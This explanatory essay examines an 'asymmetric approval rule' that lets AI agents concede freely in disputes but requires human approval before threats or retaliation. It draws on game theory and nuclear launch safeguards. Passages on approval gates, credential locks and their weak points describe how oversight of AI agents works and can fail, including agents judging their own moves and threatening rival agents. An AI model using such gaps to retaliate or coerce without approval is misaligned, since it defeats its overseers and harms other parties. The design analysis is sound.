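# Letting AI agents de-escalate on their own while requiring human approval to escalate

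## What does the asymmetric approval rule allow and forbid?

Under the asymmetric approval rule, an AI agent in a conflict may pause, concede or withdraw without asking anyone, but it must get a human's approval before it threatens, retaliates or coerces. An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to act on someone's behalf, for example by buying things, running servers or negotiating. Agents with different owners will sometimes be on opposite sides of a dispute. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), their dealings will probably mix cooperation and competition much as human dealings do, and delegating tasks to them may make conflicts arise faster and on a larger scale.

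### A dispute over a shared service

Suppose an online retailer and a parcel carrier rent capacity on the same address-lookup service, which can answer 1,000 queries a second. They have agreed to take half each, and each has an AI agent manage its daily operations. One busy afternoon, the carrier's account starts sending 900 queries a second, and the retailer's customers get error messages at checkout.

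This looks like an attack. The companies will renegotiate the split next week, and the carrier might gain by showing it can crowd the retailer out. But it could also be a common software fault, in which a program resends every failed query and so makes more queries fail. The retailer's agent can't tell which it is from the traffic alone.

The agent can do several things without waiting for approval. It can hold back its less urgent queries, offer the carrier 600 of the 1,000 for the rest of the day, or stop using the service and work from a week-old copy of the address list. It can also take a holding action, which is a defensive step that limits the damage without harming the other side. For example, it can keep recent answers in memory so that it has fewer queries to send.

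The retailer's agent may not retaliate without human approval. For example, it may not flood the service with junk queries of its own, or tell the carrier's agent that the retailer will print the carrier's late-delivery figures on every product page unless the traffic stops. To do either, it must send a request to a human, such as the operations manager, and wait. It goes ahead only if she approves, so it must hold back even if she is in a meeting and never sees the request.

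The rule allows escalation with human approval, so the manager can approve the flood at 2:05. It also allows the agent to keep claiming its 500 queries instead of giving way. The agent can stop an approved escalation on its own, so if the flood begins at 2:05, the agent can call it off at 2:10 without asking. Restarting it at 2:20 would escalate the conflict again and, on a plain reading of the rule, would need a second approval.

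### The terms

Escalation is a move that raises the intensity or widens the scope of a conflict, and de-escalation is a move that reduces either. Flooding the service with more queries raises the intensity, while extending the dispute to the product pages widens the scope. Whether a move escalates also depends on how the other side sees it. A carrier might tolerate a flood of queries but treat the published figures as a serious attack. Some moves are hard to classify, such as when a retailer cuts off the carrier's access to a server the retailer owns, which both protects the retailer and punishes the carrier.

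The asymmetric approval rule uses "escalate" only in the strategist's sense, but engineers who build agents use the word to mean "refer upwards". *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption that passes a decision to a higher authority and resumes the agent's work only when that authority answers. In that sense, the retailer's agent escalates every time it consults the manager, even when she tells it to back down.

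In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), a party makes a threat when it demands that an agent give up some asset X and announces that it will otherwise do Y, which harms the agent's side and which the party would have no interest in doing for its own sake. The paper's example is a competitor who tells a business to leave the local market or face $100 worth of negative advertising. If the retailer's agent announces that it will switch to its backup list should the overload continue, it isn't making a threat, because it would switch anyway. Announcing that it will print the late-delivery figures is a threat, because the retailer wants to print them only to put pressure on the other side. The broader term "coercive move" covers both the threat of harm and the harm itself when the aim is to change what another party does.

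Bargaining theory also defines a concession plainly. In the monotonic concession protocol, which *A negotiating protocol for group decision support systems* (2021) describes, two agents each open with the offer that is best for itself. If neither offer satisfies both, one or both agents must make a new offer that gives the other side more utility (a number for how much a party values an outcome) and itself less. The rounds continue until the offers meet. Offering the carrier 600 queries when the agreed share was 500 is a concession of this kind. With a pause, the retailer loses only time. The rule lets the agent do either, although how much the retailer gives up may differ greatly between them.

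At the approval gate, the agent must stop and wait for a human's decision. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of stop. A checkpoint stops the agent at a fixed step in the work, however confident it is. In the other kind, the agent decides to stop, for example because its inputs conflict or the situation is outside its remit. The gate in the asymmetric approval rule is meant to work like a checkpoint, since confidence never entitles the agent to retaliate without approval. But conflicts have no fixed steps at which to place the gate, so something has to recognise that a proposed message is a threat. If the agent does this, the checkpoint still depends on the agent's judgement.

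The gate also has to be narrower than the one engineers usually build, holding back only the escalatory move. In the five-plane design, the agent's execution stops until the answer comes. An agent that stopped completely while the manager was in her meeting could not make the concessions the rule allows.

Other proposals use different criteria for human approval. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes that an agent refer a decision to a human when a rule flatly prohibits the action, when the action is irreversible, or when the agent cannot tell whether it is permissible. These criteria apply whether the action escalates or de-escalates. If the retailer's agent tried to sign away its share of the service for good, that test would refer the decision to a human because it is irreversible, while the asymmetric approval rule would allow it as a concession. The asymmetric approval rule would, however,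 require approval for a thirty-second junk flood, which might pass the irreversibility test.

### Where the human stands

Debates about automated systems usually describe the human's role in relation to a "loop", the process of making a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined three such roles for robotic weapons, and writers still cite its definitions. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. The report also warned that when supervision is too limited to matter, a human who is nominally on the loop is effectively out of it.

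In the retailer's case, the manager is in the loop for escalation but at best on the loop for de-escalation. She can watch the agent's offers and withdraw one she dislikes, but only before the carrier's agent accepts it. If the two agents settle in a few seconds, she is out of the loop for concessions, even if the company's policy document describes her role differently.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the US Department of Defense should stop describing humans as in, on or out of the loop, partly because the label depends on where one draws the loop. For example, adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the loop is driving the car, the driver is in it, because she steers and decides when to switch the system on. If the loop is keeping a distance from the car in front, she only supervises, so she is on it. The labels are no clearer in military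 use. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, counts a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. By that standard, a manager who told her agent in January to answer every attack in kind would be out of the loop when it answered one in June.

The objection has force against anyone who calls a whole system "human in the loop" without saying more, but it is weaker against a rule that names the moves a human must approve. The retailer can say exactly which messages need the manager's approval without settling whether she is in the loop for the dispute as a whole.

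*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that how far an agent acts without its user is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. On its five-level scale, the user is an approver who signs off on consequential actions at level four, and an observer who can only use an emergency off-switch at level five. The paper assigns one level to the whole agent, whereas the asymmetric approval rule sets separate levels for escalating and de-escalating a conflict. Each direction can require approval or not, so there are four possible designs.

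| Design | De-escalation | Escalation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free both ways | Free | Free | An agent that runs the retailer's account by itself, with only an off-switch for the manager |
| Gated both ways | Gated | Gated | An agent that must consult the manager before every offer and every threat |
| Asymmetric approval rule | Free | Gated | The retailer's agent in the dispute above |
| Reverse rule | Gated | Free | A debt-collection agent that sends penalty notices by itself but needs a manager's approval to waive one |

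The reverse rule, which lets agents escalate on their own but requires human approval to de-escalate, can also make sense. A company that worries mainly about its money will want a human to approve anything that gives money away, and many commercial agents work under such limits. Dead Hand, the Soviet system for ensuring nuclear retaliation after a strike had killed the leadership, was also closer to this rule.

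### Two ways for a conflict to go wrong

The best design depends a good deal on how conflicts escalate. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed two opposite explanations in his classic 1976 book on misperception in international politics. He restated them in a few pages in *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988).

In the spiral model, also called the World War I model, two states have differences they could bridge, but each exaggerates the other's hostility. Each relies on threats to prevent war, and the threats confirm the other's fears. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), a handout for a course on American foreign policy, describes how the side that punished first then sees the other grow more belligerent, concludes that its punishment was too mild, and punishes harder.

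Now suppose the carrier's traffic came from a software fault. The retailer's agent responds by flooding the service, and the carrier's agent detects what looks like an attack and retaliates. By three o'clock the two companies have a real dispute, and each has logs in which the other appears to have started it.

The deterrence model, or World War II model, describes the opposite case. An aggressive state underestimates its opponents' willingness to fight, partly because it mistakes their offers of compromise for weakness. The MIT handout identifies two errors. First, the conciliatory side wrongly expects concessions to improve the aggressor's behaviour. Then the aggressor, having learned that pressure works, wrongly dismisses the threats that come when its opponent loses patience. If the carrier meant to crowd the retailer out, it learns from the offer of 600 queries that flooding works. It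 floods again on Thursday and asks for 700, and when the manager finally approves a threat, the carrier assumes it is a bluff.

The same concession therefore calms one opponent and emboldens another. Jervis concludes that the two camps mostly disagree about what the opponent wants, which the retailer's agent cannot see at two o'clock. According to the MIT handout, concessions are riskier when the other side is an aggressor and knows it, when its claims are illegitimate, when it is strong, or when what it gains helps it to take more later. An afternoon's capacity on an address service would give the carrier little help in taking more, but a copy of the retailer's customer list would give it more.

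The asymmetric approval rule favours restraint before anyone knows what kind of opponent the agent faces. Until a human answers, the agent can err only by being too soft. It can look weak to an aggressor, but it cannot frighten a nervous neighbour with a threat nobody approved. Jervis gives some support for this choice. He thinks that, on balance, states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it, partly because threatening acts are dramatic and cooperative ones pass almost unnoticed. His judgement is hedged and concerns statesmen, so it does not settle how often one company's software misreads another's. Language models can at least describe the danger of frightening an opponent. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found that in simulated nuclear crises, the reasoning of Anthropic's model Claude included clear accounts of an escalation spiral.

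Jervis's argument supports the rule only in part, though. He warns that rising hostility does not prove there is a spiral. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly harsh threats and measures through the 1930s, but he thinks this largely revealed aims that were already incompatible. He also thinks that, because intentions remain uncertain, a state should choose policies that will not fail disastrously if its assumptions are wrong. For him, that means combining reassurance with firmness and a credible willingness to fight. Under the asymmetric approval rule, an agent can offer reassurance on its own but needs human approval for firm measures. Those measures will deter an opponent only if it believes that a human will approve them in time.

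The rule still has two main drawbacks. One is response delay, the time between a hostile act and the agent's answer, including the wait for approval. When the carrier takes 900 queries a second, the retailer is 400 short of its share of 500. If it needs the full 500, a ten-minute wait for the manager leaves 240,000 queries unanswered. The other is exploitation. A carrier that knows the rule can manufacture incidents to collect concessions. If each concession permanently gives the carrier another 100 queries a second, the fifth leaves the retailer with nothing. Delay also makes exploitation worse, because the longer the manager takes to answer, the more reason the agent has to make another concession to calm the carrier while it waits.

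## Why treat escalation and de-escalation differently?

An approval gate that makes an agent slower and easier to exploit is worth having only if it prevents a worse problem, attacks on opponents who meant no harm. This depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how often the agent makes it.

### How sure should an agent be before it strikes back?

In the dispute over the address-lookup service, let p be the probability that the carrier's overload is an attack rather than a software fault. If the retailer's agent floods the service and there was no attack, the retailer loses S, because it has hurt a business partner without cause and may have started a real dispute. If the agent holds back and there was an attack, the retailer loses L. For simplicity, a correct decision carries no loss.

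Striking back then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × S, and holding back has an expected loss of p × L. Striking back is better only when (1 − p) × S is smaller than p × L, which rearranges to:

p > S / (S + L)

Suppose S is 90 and L is 10, measured in the same unit. The agent should then strike back only if it is more than 90% sure of an attack. If the values are swapped, it needs to be only more than 10% sure. The swapped values might suit a case where the agent's only planned response is a stern warning and an apology would make up for a mistaken one, but a real attack would take the checkout down on the busiest weekend of the year. The formula therefore favours restraint only where a false alarm does more damage than a missed attack.

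A 90% threshold is hard to reach. Suppose one overload in five is an attack, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 4. The agent finds a clue that is four times as common in attacks as in faults, such as an angry email from the carrier that morning. The odds become 4 to 4, a 50% chance of an attack. To get past 90%, the clue would have to be more than 36 times as common in attacks as in faults.

In principle the agent could apply this threshold by itself, but the weak point is its estimate of p. If the agent reads hostility into ordinary faults, as Jervis thought statesmen often do, it may put the probability at 95% when the true figure is 60%, and the formula will then favor a strike that the true figure would rule out. A human can correct the estimate if she knows something the agent doesn't, or can find it out, as the manager can by phoning the carrier.

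### When does human review pay?

In a hypothetical example, agents make 100 requests to escalate, of which 30 are mistaken and 70 are sound. The manager stops 24 of the mistaken requests but also wrongly blocks 7 of the sound ones. Waiting for her causes a loss of 2 units on each of the 63 sound requests she approves. Real reviewers may do much better or worse than these figures.

Compared with an agent that escalates without asking, review saves 24 × S. It costs 7 × L for the wrongly blocked requests, plus 63 × 2 = 126 for the delay. With S at 90 and L at 10, the retailer gains 2,160 − 70 − 126 = 1,964. With the values swapped, it loses 516 (240 − 630 − 126 = −516). Most of that loss comes from the seven sound requests that the manager turned down, which now cost 90 each, rather than from the delay.

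The retailer could also forbid escalation altogether. The table gives the total loss over the same 100 incidents under each policy.

| False alarm costs (S) | Ignored attack costs (L) | Agent escalates freely | Human reviews | Agent never escalates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 2,700 | 736 | 700 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,500 | 776 | 3,500 |
| 10 | 90 | 300 | 816 | 6,300 |

In the top row, where false alarms do the most harm, a flat ban does slightly better than the manager. Ignoring an attack does so little harm there that checking each request isn't worthwhile. In the bottom row, the agent should go ahead without review. Review is the best policy in between. If S and L always add up to 100, it has the lowest loss over a wide range, with S between about 27 and 89. But the case for review is weakest at the two extremes, and one of them is where people worry most about false alarms.

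The last column probably makes the ban look better than it is, since an opponent who knows that the agent will never strike back has more reason to attack. The other columns are based on 100 separate incidents, but in a running dispute one mistaken strike can provoke the next.

### How one error becomes a feud

Game theorists study such disputes with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version political scientist Robert Axelrod used for his computer tournaments in the 1980s, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but two players who keep cooperating score more than two who keep defecting.

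Axelrod invited people to submit programs to two tournaments. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move, won both. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving programs running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs.

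Those programs never made a move by mistake. Suppose the carrier means to cooperate in round 3, but a software fault makes it defect. C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier, tit-for-tat | C | C | D (error) | C | D | C | D |
| Retailer, tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Carrier, tit-for-two-tats | C | C | D (error) | C | C | C | C |
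| Retailer, tit-for-two-tats | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |

When both play tit-for-tat, the retailer punishes the error by defecting in round 4, the carrier punishes that defection in round 5, and they keep alternating. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another error may restore cooperation, or it may make both defect in the same round, after which they keep defecting for 1 point each until the next error. In a long enough game, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four possible combinations of moves, and the average falls to 2.25. This holds however rare the errors are, because rarer errors start fewer feuds but each feud lasts longer.

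Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its opponent has defected twice in a row, so a single error doesn't start a feud. If 1% of moves go wrong at random, the chance that a cooperative partner defects by accident in two given consecutive rounds is 1 in 10,000. However, the strategy also doesn't retaliate against a real attacker's first defection.

While it waits for the manager, an agent under the asymmetric approval rule behaves a little like tit-for-two-tats, because it leaves the first hostile act unanswered. But the agent may not answer the second, which tit-for-two-tats always does.

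When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of the moves in Axelrod's tournament, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat lost its lead. Otto Borufsen's program, one of those that overtook it, plays much like tit-for-tat but has extra routines for getting out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, less than the average and less than tit-for-tat's 70%, so the result doesn't show that the most cooperative program wins. The comparison is also a bit unfair to the original entrants, who would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had known that some moves would be flipped.

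Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list generosity and contrition as ways for a program to cope with errors. A generous player lets some defections pass, and a contrite player that defected by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. They also consider Pavlov, a strategy that switches its move whenever the last payoff was low. Contrition would suit the carrier's agent, provided it notices that the fault was its own, but the retailer's agent was not at fault and can only be generous.

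Generosity helps human players too. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, paired people with a computer partner they believed was a person. Errors reduced cooperation when the partner played strict tit-for-tat, but a more generous partner counteracted this effect.

### How people play when mistakes are possible

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports the most informative experiment on this, with 384 people at a Harvard laboratory. Each game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted eight rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points depending on the treatment, so the benefit-to-cost ratio was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4.

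In the main treatments, the computer changed one move in eight to its opposite. For the ratio of 4, the researchers also ran sessions with an error rate of 1 in 16 and sessions with no errors. Players learned when the computer had changed their own move, but never when it had changed their partner's. They therefore had to guess what their partner had intended, much like the retailer's agent, which has to guess the intention behind the traffic it sees.

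When errors were possible and the ratio was 2 or more, players kept cooperating after their partner's first defection 63–77% of the time, compared with 42% in the sessions without errors. Many explained afterwards that they had attributed the first defection to a mistake. Players who had already punished a partner were also more likely to return to cooperation when errors were possible. At the ratio of 4, they did so in 32% of cases with the higher error rate and 47% with the lower one, compared with 19% without errors.

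The researchers then used simulations to estimate how many points each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies that people played. The table gives five of the results. "Grim" cooperates until either player defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

| Strategy | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
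| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Grim | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |

At the three higher ratios, the best strategy anyone used always let a first defection pass, but it was not always quick to forgive. At 4 it was tit-for-two-tats. At 2.5 it was a version that punishes twice after two defections in a row, and at 2 it was a form of Grim that gives up on cooperation for good after two bad rounds in a row.

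Always defecting did best at the ratio of 1.5. The gains from cooperation there are so small that, with errors this frequent, no pair of cooperative strategies is stable, because a player can always do better by switching to something more selfish. Players in this treatment were right to forgive a first defection rarely, and they did so less than a third of the time. The same logic would apply to the retailer and the carrier if they had little to gain from each other's goodwill.

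The table supports leniency less strongly than the paper's title might suggest. At the ratio of 4, tit-for-two-tats beats ordinary tit-for-tat by only about 2%. One likely reason is that a feud has little time to do damage in a game of eight rounds. Both strategies beat Grim and constant defection by larger margins. Unconditional cooperation is never the best strategy, and at the ratio of 2 it does worse than always defecting. Letting the first defection pass worked for players who were prepared to retaliate against later ones. Under the asymmetric approval rule, the agent can let a defection pass on its own, but a human has to approve any retaliation.

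Patience also has a known weakness. An opponent that defects every other round never defects twice running, so tit-for-two-tats never punishes it.

One of the experiment's findings has been replicated. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, re-ran 18 experiments and found a significant effect in the original direction in 11 of them. One of the 18 was the Harvard experiment, which they used to test whether people cooperate more at a ratio of 2 than at 1.5. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists that test as a success in its entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. The test measured the overall level of cooperation, so the figures on forgiving a first defection still come only from the original data.

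Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) infer that much of the players' earlier patience was an attempt to work out what their partner intended. In *It's the thought that counts*, they ran the game again with the same 1 in 8 error rate but showed players what their partner had meant to do. Cooperation rose to the level of games without errors. More than two-thirds of the players used strategies that ignored the actual moves and responded only to intentions. Players didn't become more lenient, and they switched to simpler strategies that looked back one round at most.

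If patience substitutes for knowing the other side's intentions, an approval gate is most valuable when someone uses the pause to find out what those intentions are. A manager who phones the carrier at 2:05 may learn more in a minute than the agent could infer from an afternoon of traffic. The manager adds much less by approving or refusing based on the agent's summary.

Messages between agents can also sometimes restore cooperation. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), language-model agents played a game with random errors. A model with a neutral persona returned to cooperation after mutual defection 22% of the time when it could send messages and 9% of the time when it could not. The messages helped when they were honest, because a partner could then tell an error from an attempt to exploit it.

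Conciliatory actions, like conciliatory words, can calm an opponent. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a game in which each agent picks a number, and a higher number takes profit from the other agent. The researchers forced one agent's number up to 5.625 in round 6, and its opponent retaliated by choosing 5. When they then forced the number down to 2.5, the opponent went back to a cooperative 3.75. This was a single staged incident, but in it a model reciprocated both escalation and de-escalation, as tit-for-tat does.

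### Making the first concession

Tit-for-two-tats can prevent a feud but can't end one, because two players who have both defected twice will go on defecting until an error or a deliberate gesture breaks the pattern. In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for making such a gesture, with the Cold War arms race in mind. He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT.

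One side declares that it wants to reduce tension, then announces a small concession and carries it out without requiring anything in return. The next concession is larger if the other side reciprocates; otherwise, the risks stay small. The concessions should vary in type, and the side making them keeps its ability to retaliate and uses it if the opponent takes advantage.

Starting without an agreement matters because agreements are hardest to reach when people most need them. Macmillan's psychology textbook, which presents GRIT as an alternative to war or surrender, describes how people in a crisis judge more rigidly and struggle to communicate, so each side tends to threaten or retaliate. A unilateral step needs nobody's consent. For example, the retailer's agent might tell the carrier's agent that it will postpone its catalogue updates until three o'clock, do so, and watch whether the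 carrier's traffic drops.

The best-known example is President Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states held back too. By August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. The sequence fits Osgood's method well, but the Cuban missile crisis less than a year earlier had given both superpowers other reasons to want an agreement, so we can't tell how much the announcement itself achieved.

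Laboratory tests can separate these things better. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), 32 groups and 32 individuals each played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one of four programmed opponents. The GRIT opponent stated its general intention, announced its moves truthfully and retaliated to some extent when the other side exploited it. Of the other three, one used announcements to deceive, one played tit-for-tat in silence, and one cooperated half the time. Both groups and individuals cooperated more with the GRIT opponent than with any of the others.

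The difference disappeared towards the end of the last ten rounds. By then all four programs were cooperating consistently and without announcements, so the most likely explanation is that steady cooperation eventually wins people over, whatever came before it. GRIT won them over sooner. The experiment doesn't show how much of that lead came from GRIT's concessions and how much from its announcements, since the tit-for-tat opponent couldn't make any announcements. Announcements alone were evidently not enough, because the deceptive opponent made them too.

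GRIT gives the asymmetric approval rule some support, since it depends on one side being free to make the first conciliatory move. An agent that needed a manager's approval for every small gesture would make fewer of them. But Osgood tied the size of each concession to the opponent's response, and the rule has no such condition, so it would let the retailer's agent make a fifth concession after the carrier had ignored four.

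### Can the move be undone?

Perhaps the most intuitive argument for the rule is that an agent can usually undo a pause but cannot undo a strike. If the retailer's agent holds back its queries at 2:00 and the manager thinks this was a mistake, the agent can resume them at 2:10. If it floods the service at 2:00, stopping later won't reverse the carrier's failed deliveries and may not restore the carrier's opinion of the retailer.

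A small change to the earlier formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that waiting ten minutes would reveal for certain whether the carrier is attacking, and that the wait costs d if it is. The agent can still strike back afterwards, so it risks losing only d by waiting, not the whole of L. It should strike at once only when:

p > S / (S + d)

With S at 90 and d at 2, the threshold rises from 90% to about 98%. The increase is larger with the swapped values. With S at 10, an agent that has to decide once and for all should strike if the probability of an attack is above 10%, but an agent that can wait and find out should strike immediately only if the probability is above 83%. Even where ignoring an attack would be disastrous, a short delay that settles the question is usually worth it.

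Review lost 516 in the earlier example, with those same values, because the imaginary manager didn't find out for certain which attacks were real. She refused approval in seven real attacks, and those refusals, at 90 each, caused most of the loss. A pause keeps the choice open only until someone makes it, and the result then depends on how good the decision is. The argument also fails when waiting does a lot of harm. If the whole loss occurs within the ten minutes, d equals L and the threshold drops back to 10%.

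Reversibility also doesn't match the rule's line between escalation and de-escalation, since some concessions are permanent. If the retailer's agent gives up 100 queries a second for the last six hours of the day, the retailer gets them back the next day. Giving them up permanently would lose the retailer 1,460 times as much capacity in the first year alone. Even a pause can be final if something expires in the meantime, as when an agent stops bidding and the auction closes.

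The argument therefore supports letting an agent make temporary concessions freely but treating permanent ones with nearly as much caution as a strike. In the formula, S stands for the harm of acting on a wrong guess, whether or not the action is hostile. An agent also acts on a wrong guess if it gives the carrier its customer list to calm what looks like a dispute but is only a software fault. The manager can't undo that disclosure, whereas she can end the flood of queries with one instruction.

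## How do nuclear and autonomous-weapons rules divide authority?

Launching a nuclear missile is the extreme case of an irreversible action. The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in underground silos, and no signal can recall or destroy one after launch. The safeguards therefore have to work before launch, and several resemble the asymmetric approval rule.

### How a crew launches a Minuteman

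Two officers share each shift in an underground launch control centre. When a launch order arrives, they compare its authorisation code with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. If both agree that the order is valid, they put their launch keys into the control panel and turn them at the same time. The keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. The crew of a second centre must normally do the same before a launch can happen.

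The two-person rule is best known for its use with nuclear weapons, where it is meant to stop any one person from launching one by accident or out of malice.

A Minuteman squadron has five launch centres, all connected to the same 50 missiles. As former launch officers describe the system, one crew's key turn counts as a single vote, and a vote from a second centre launches the missiles. If only one vote arrives, a timer starts, and any other centre can send a command to inhibit the launch before the timer runs out. If none does, the missiles launch on the one vote, since the other centres may have been destroyed.

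An immediate launch therefore requires two centres, although any one centre can object. This is close to the asymmetric approval rule but differs greatly in how it treats silence. An agent that gets no answer must keep holding back, whereas a Minuteman launch goes ahead when the other centres stay silent. The timer is a compromise between the designers' worries about a rogue crew and about an enemy destroying four of the five centres.

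### Who judges the order?

The inhibit command exists to stop a crew that is acting without a valid order, not to let a crew overrule the president. The officers check whether an order is authentic, but the procedure doesn't require them to judge whether it is wise or whether the person who gave it is fit to do so. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that his order came from a sane president.

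The two-person rule also doesn't restrain the US president, because it applies only further down the chain of command. The president can order a launch alone, even if advisers object.

A company could copy the whole arrangement and gain little from it. Suppose two employees must confirm that an approval carries the manager's digital signature before the retailer's agent may flood the service. They would catch a forged approval, but not a bad one that she signed because the carrier had annoyed her that morning. To catch a bad approval, the second person needs the authority to refuse a genuine order and a judgement independent of the first person's.

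### Locks that need a code from outside

Two officers could still conspire, or someone could steal a weapon. A permissive action link guards against both. It is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents arming without the right code. The people who handle the weapon don't have the code, and higher command sends it only when authorising use. In 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft guarded by a lone American sentry. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks for US nuclear weapons in Europe. American missile submarines similarly keep some of their launch keys in a safe that nobody on board can open until the combination arrives with the launch order.

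A code restrains people only if they don't know it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Strategic Air Command, which ran US bombers and land-based missiles, had for years set the Minuteman unlocking code to eight zeros, and that the crews knew it. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. Whichever account is right, the motive Blair described is plausible. Commanders who fear being too slow have a reason to make the code ineffective, and a manager tired of approval requests has a similar reason to let an AI agent escalate without asking.

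Software engineers can copy this lock fairly easily. The retailer could give its agent an access credential that allows at most 500 queries a second, and keep the credential for a higher rate on a server that releases it only when the manager approves. An agent that wrongly concluded it was under attack could not flood the service with the credential it had. Instructing the agent not to flood the service gives much weaker protection, because it works only if the agent follows the instruction.

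The lock helps less against threats than against floods. The retailer can withhold the capacity a flood needs, but the agent can make a threat with words alone, through the same channel it uses for offers.

### Bombers that turned back

Unlike a missile, a bomber can turn round. In the 1950s the Strategic Air Command feared that a Soviet attack would destroy its bombers on the ground, but it didn't want to start a war over a false alarm. It adopted a procedure first called "fail-safe" and later "positive control". On a warning, the bombers could take off and fly towards their targets as far as a set point outside Soviet territory. Crews turned back at that point unless they had received a coded order to proceed.

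This is the nuclear procedure closest to the asymmetric approval rule. Crews needed an order to attack but could return without one, so if their radio broke, they would turn back without attacking. The procedure also resembles the ten-minute wait in the earlier formula. Taking off kept the option of striking while commanders found out whether the warning was real, and a mistaken take-off wasted mostly fuel. But an enemy who could jam the attack order could stop the counter-attack.

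In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the UN Security Council about American bombers flying towards its borders with nuclear weapons. A Soviet radar operator could see the planes but not the crews' instructions to turn back. An AI agent can create the same problem. Suppose the retailer's agent rents a thousand extra servers so that a flood can begin as soon as the manager approves it. The agent hasn't attacked anyone, but if the carrier's agent notices the servers, it may reasonably treat them as the start of an attack. Preparations that an opponent can observe may therefore need approval too.

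Keeping weapons ready while waiting is also dangerous. The Strategic Air Command kept some armed bombers in the air around the clock during the 1960s, and crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material.

### Dead Hand

Turning back when no order arrives is the wrong response if everyone who could have given the order is dead. The Soviet Union built a system for that case, officially called Perimeter and known in the West as Dead Hand. It began operating in 1985.

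According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. If the system lost contact with the leaders and its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers considered a version without the duty officers, but by most accounts the Soviet Union never deployed it.

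American bomber crews that lost contact were to return home, while under the Soviet Dead Hand system (also called Perimeter), lost contact moved the authority to retaliate down the chain of command. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, nevertheless argued that it made war less likely. A leader who received an unclear warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. Without it, he might have felt that he had to launch within minutes or lose the chance.

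Yarynich's argument has some merit. People find it easier to be patient when they are sure they can still respond later, whether they are the retailer's manager or a head of state. But the benefit he described applied only to the Soviet side. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter the United States, which did not know that the Soviets would still counter-attack if their leaders were killed.

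The design would also work badly for most AI agents, because lost contact is poor evidence of an attack. Dead Hand waited for signs of nuclear explosions as well as lost contact, and few other events produce those signs. In the dispute over the address service, the software fault that overloads the retailer's systems might also cut the agent off from the manager. An agent built like Dead Hand could treat that one fault as two separate signs of hostility and retaliate when she could not stop it. Humans can also delegate launch authority in advance without such a system.

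### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

The main American rules for weapons in general are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

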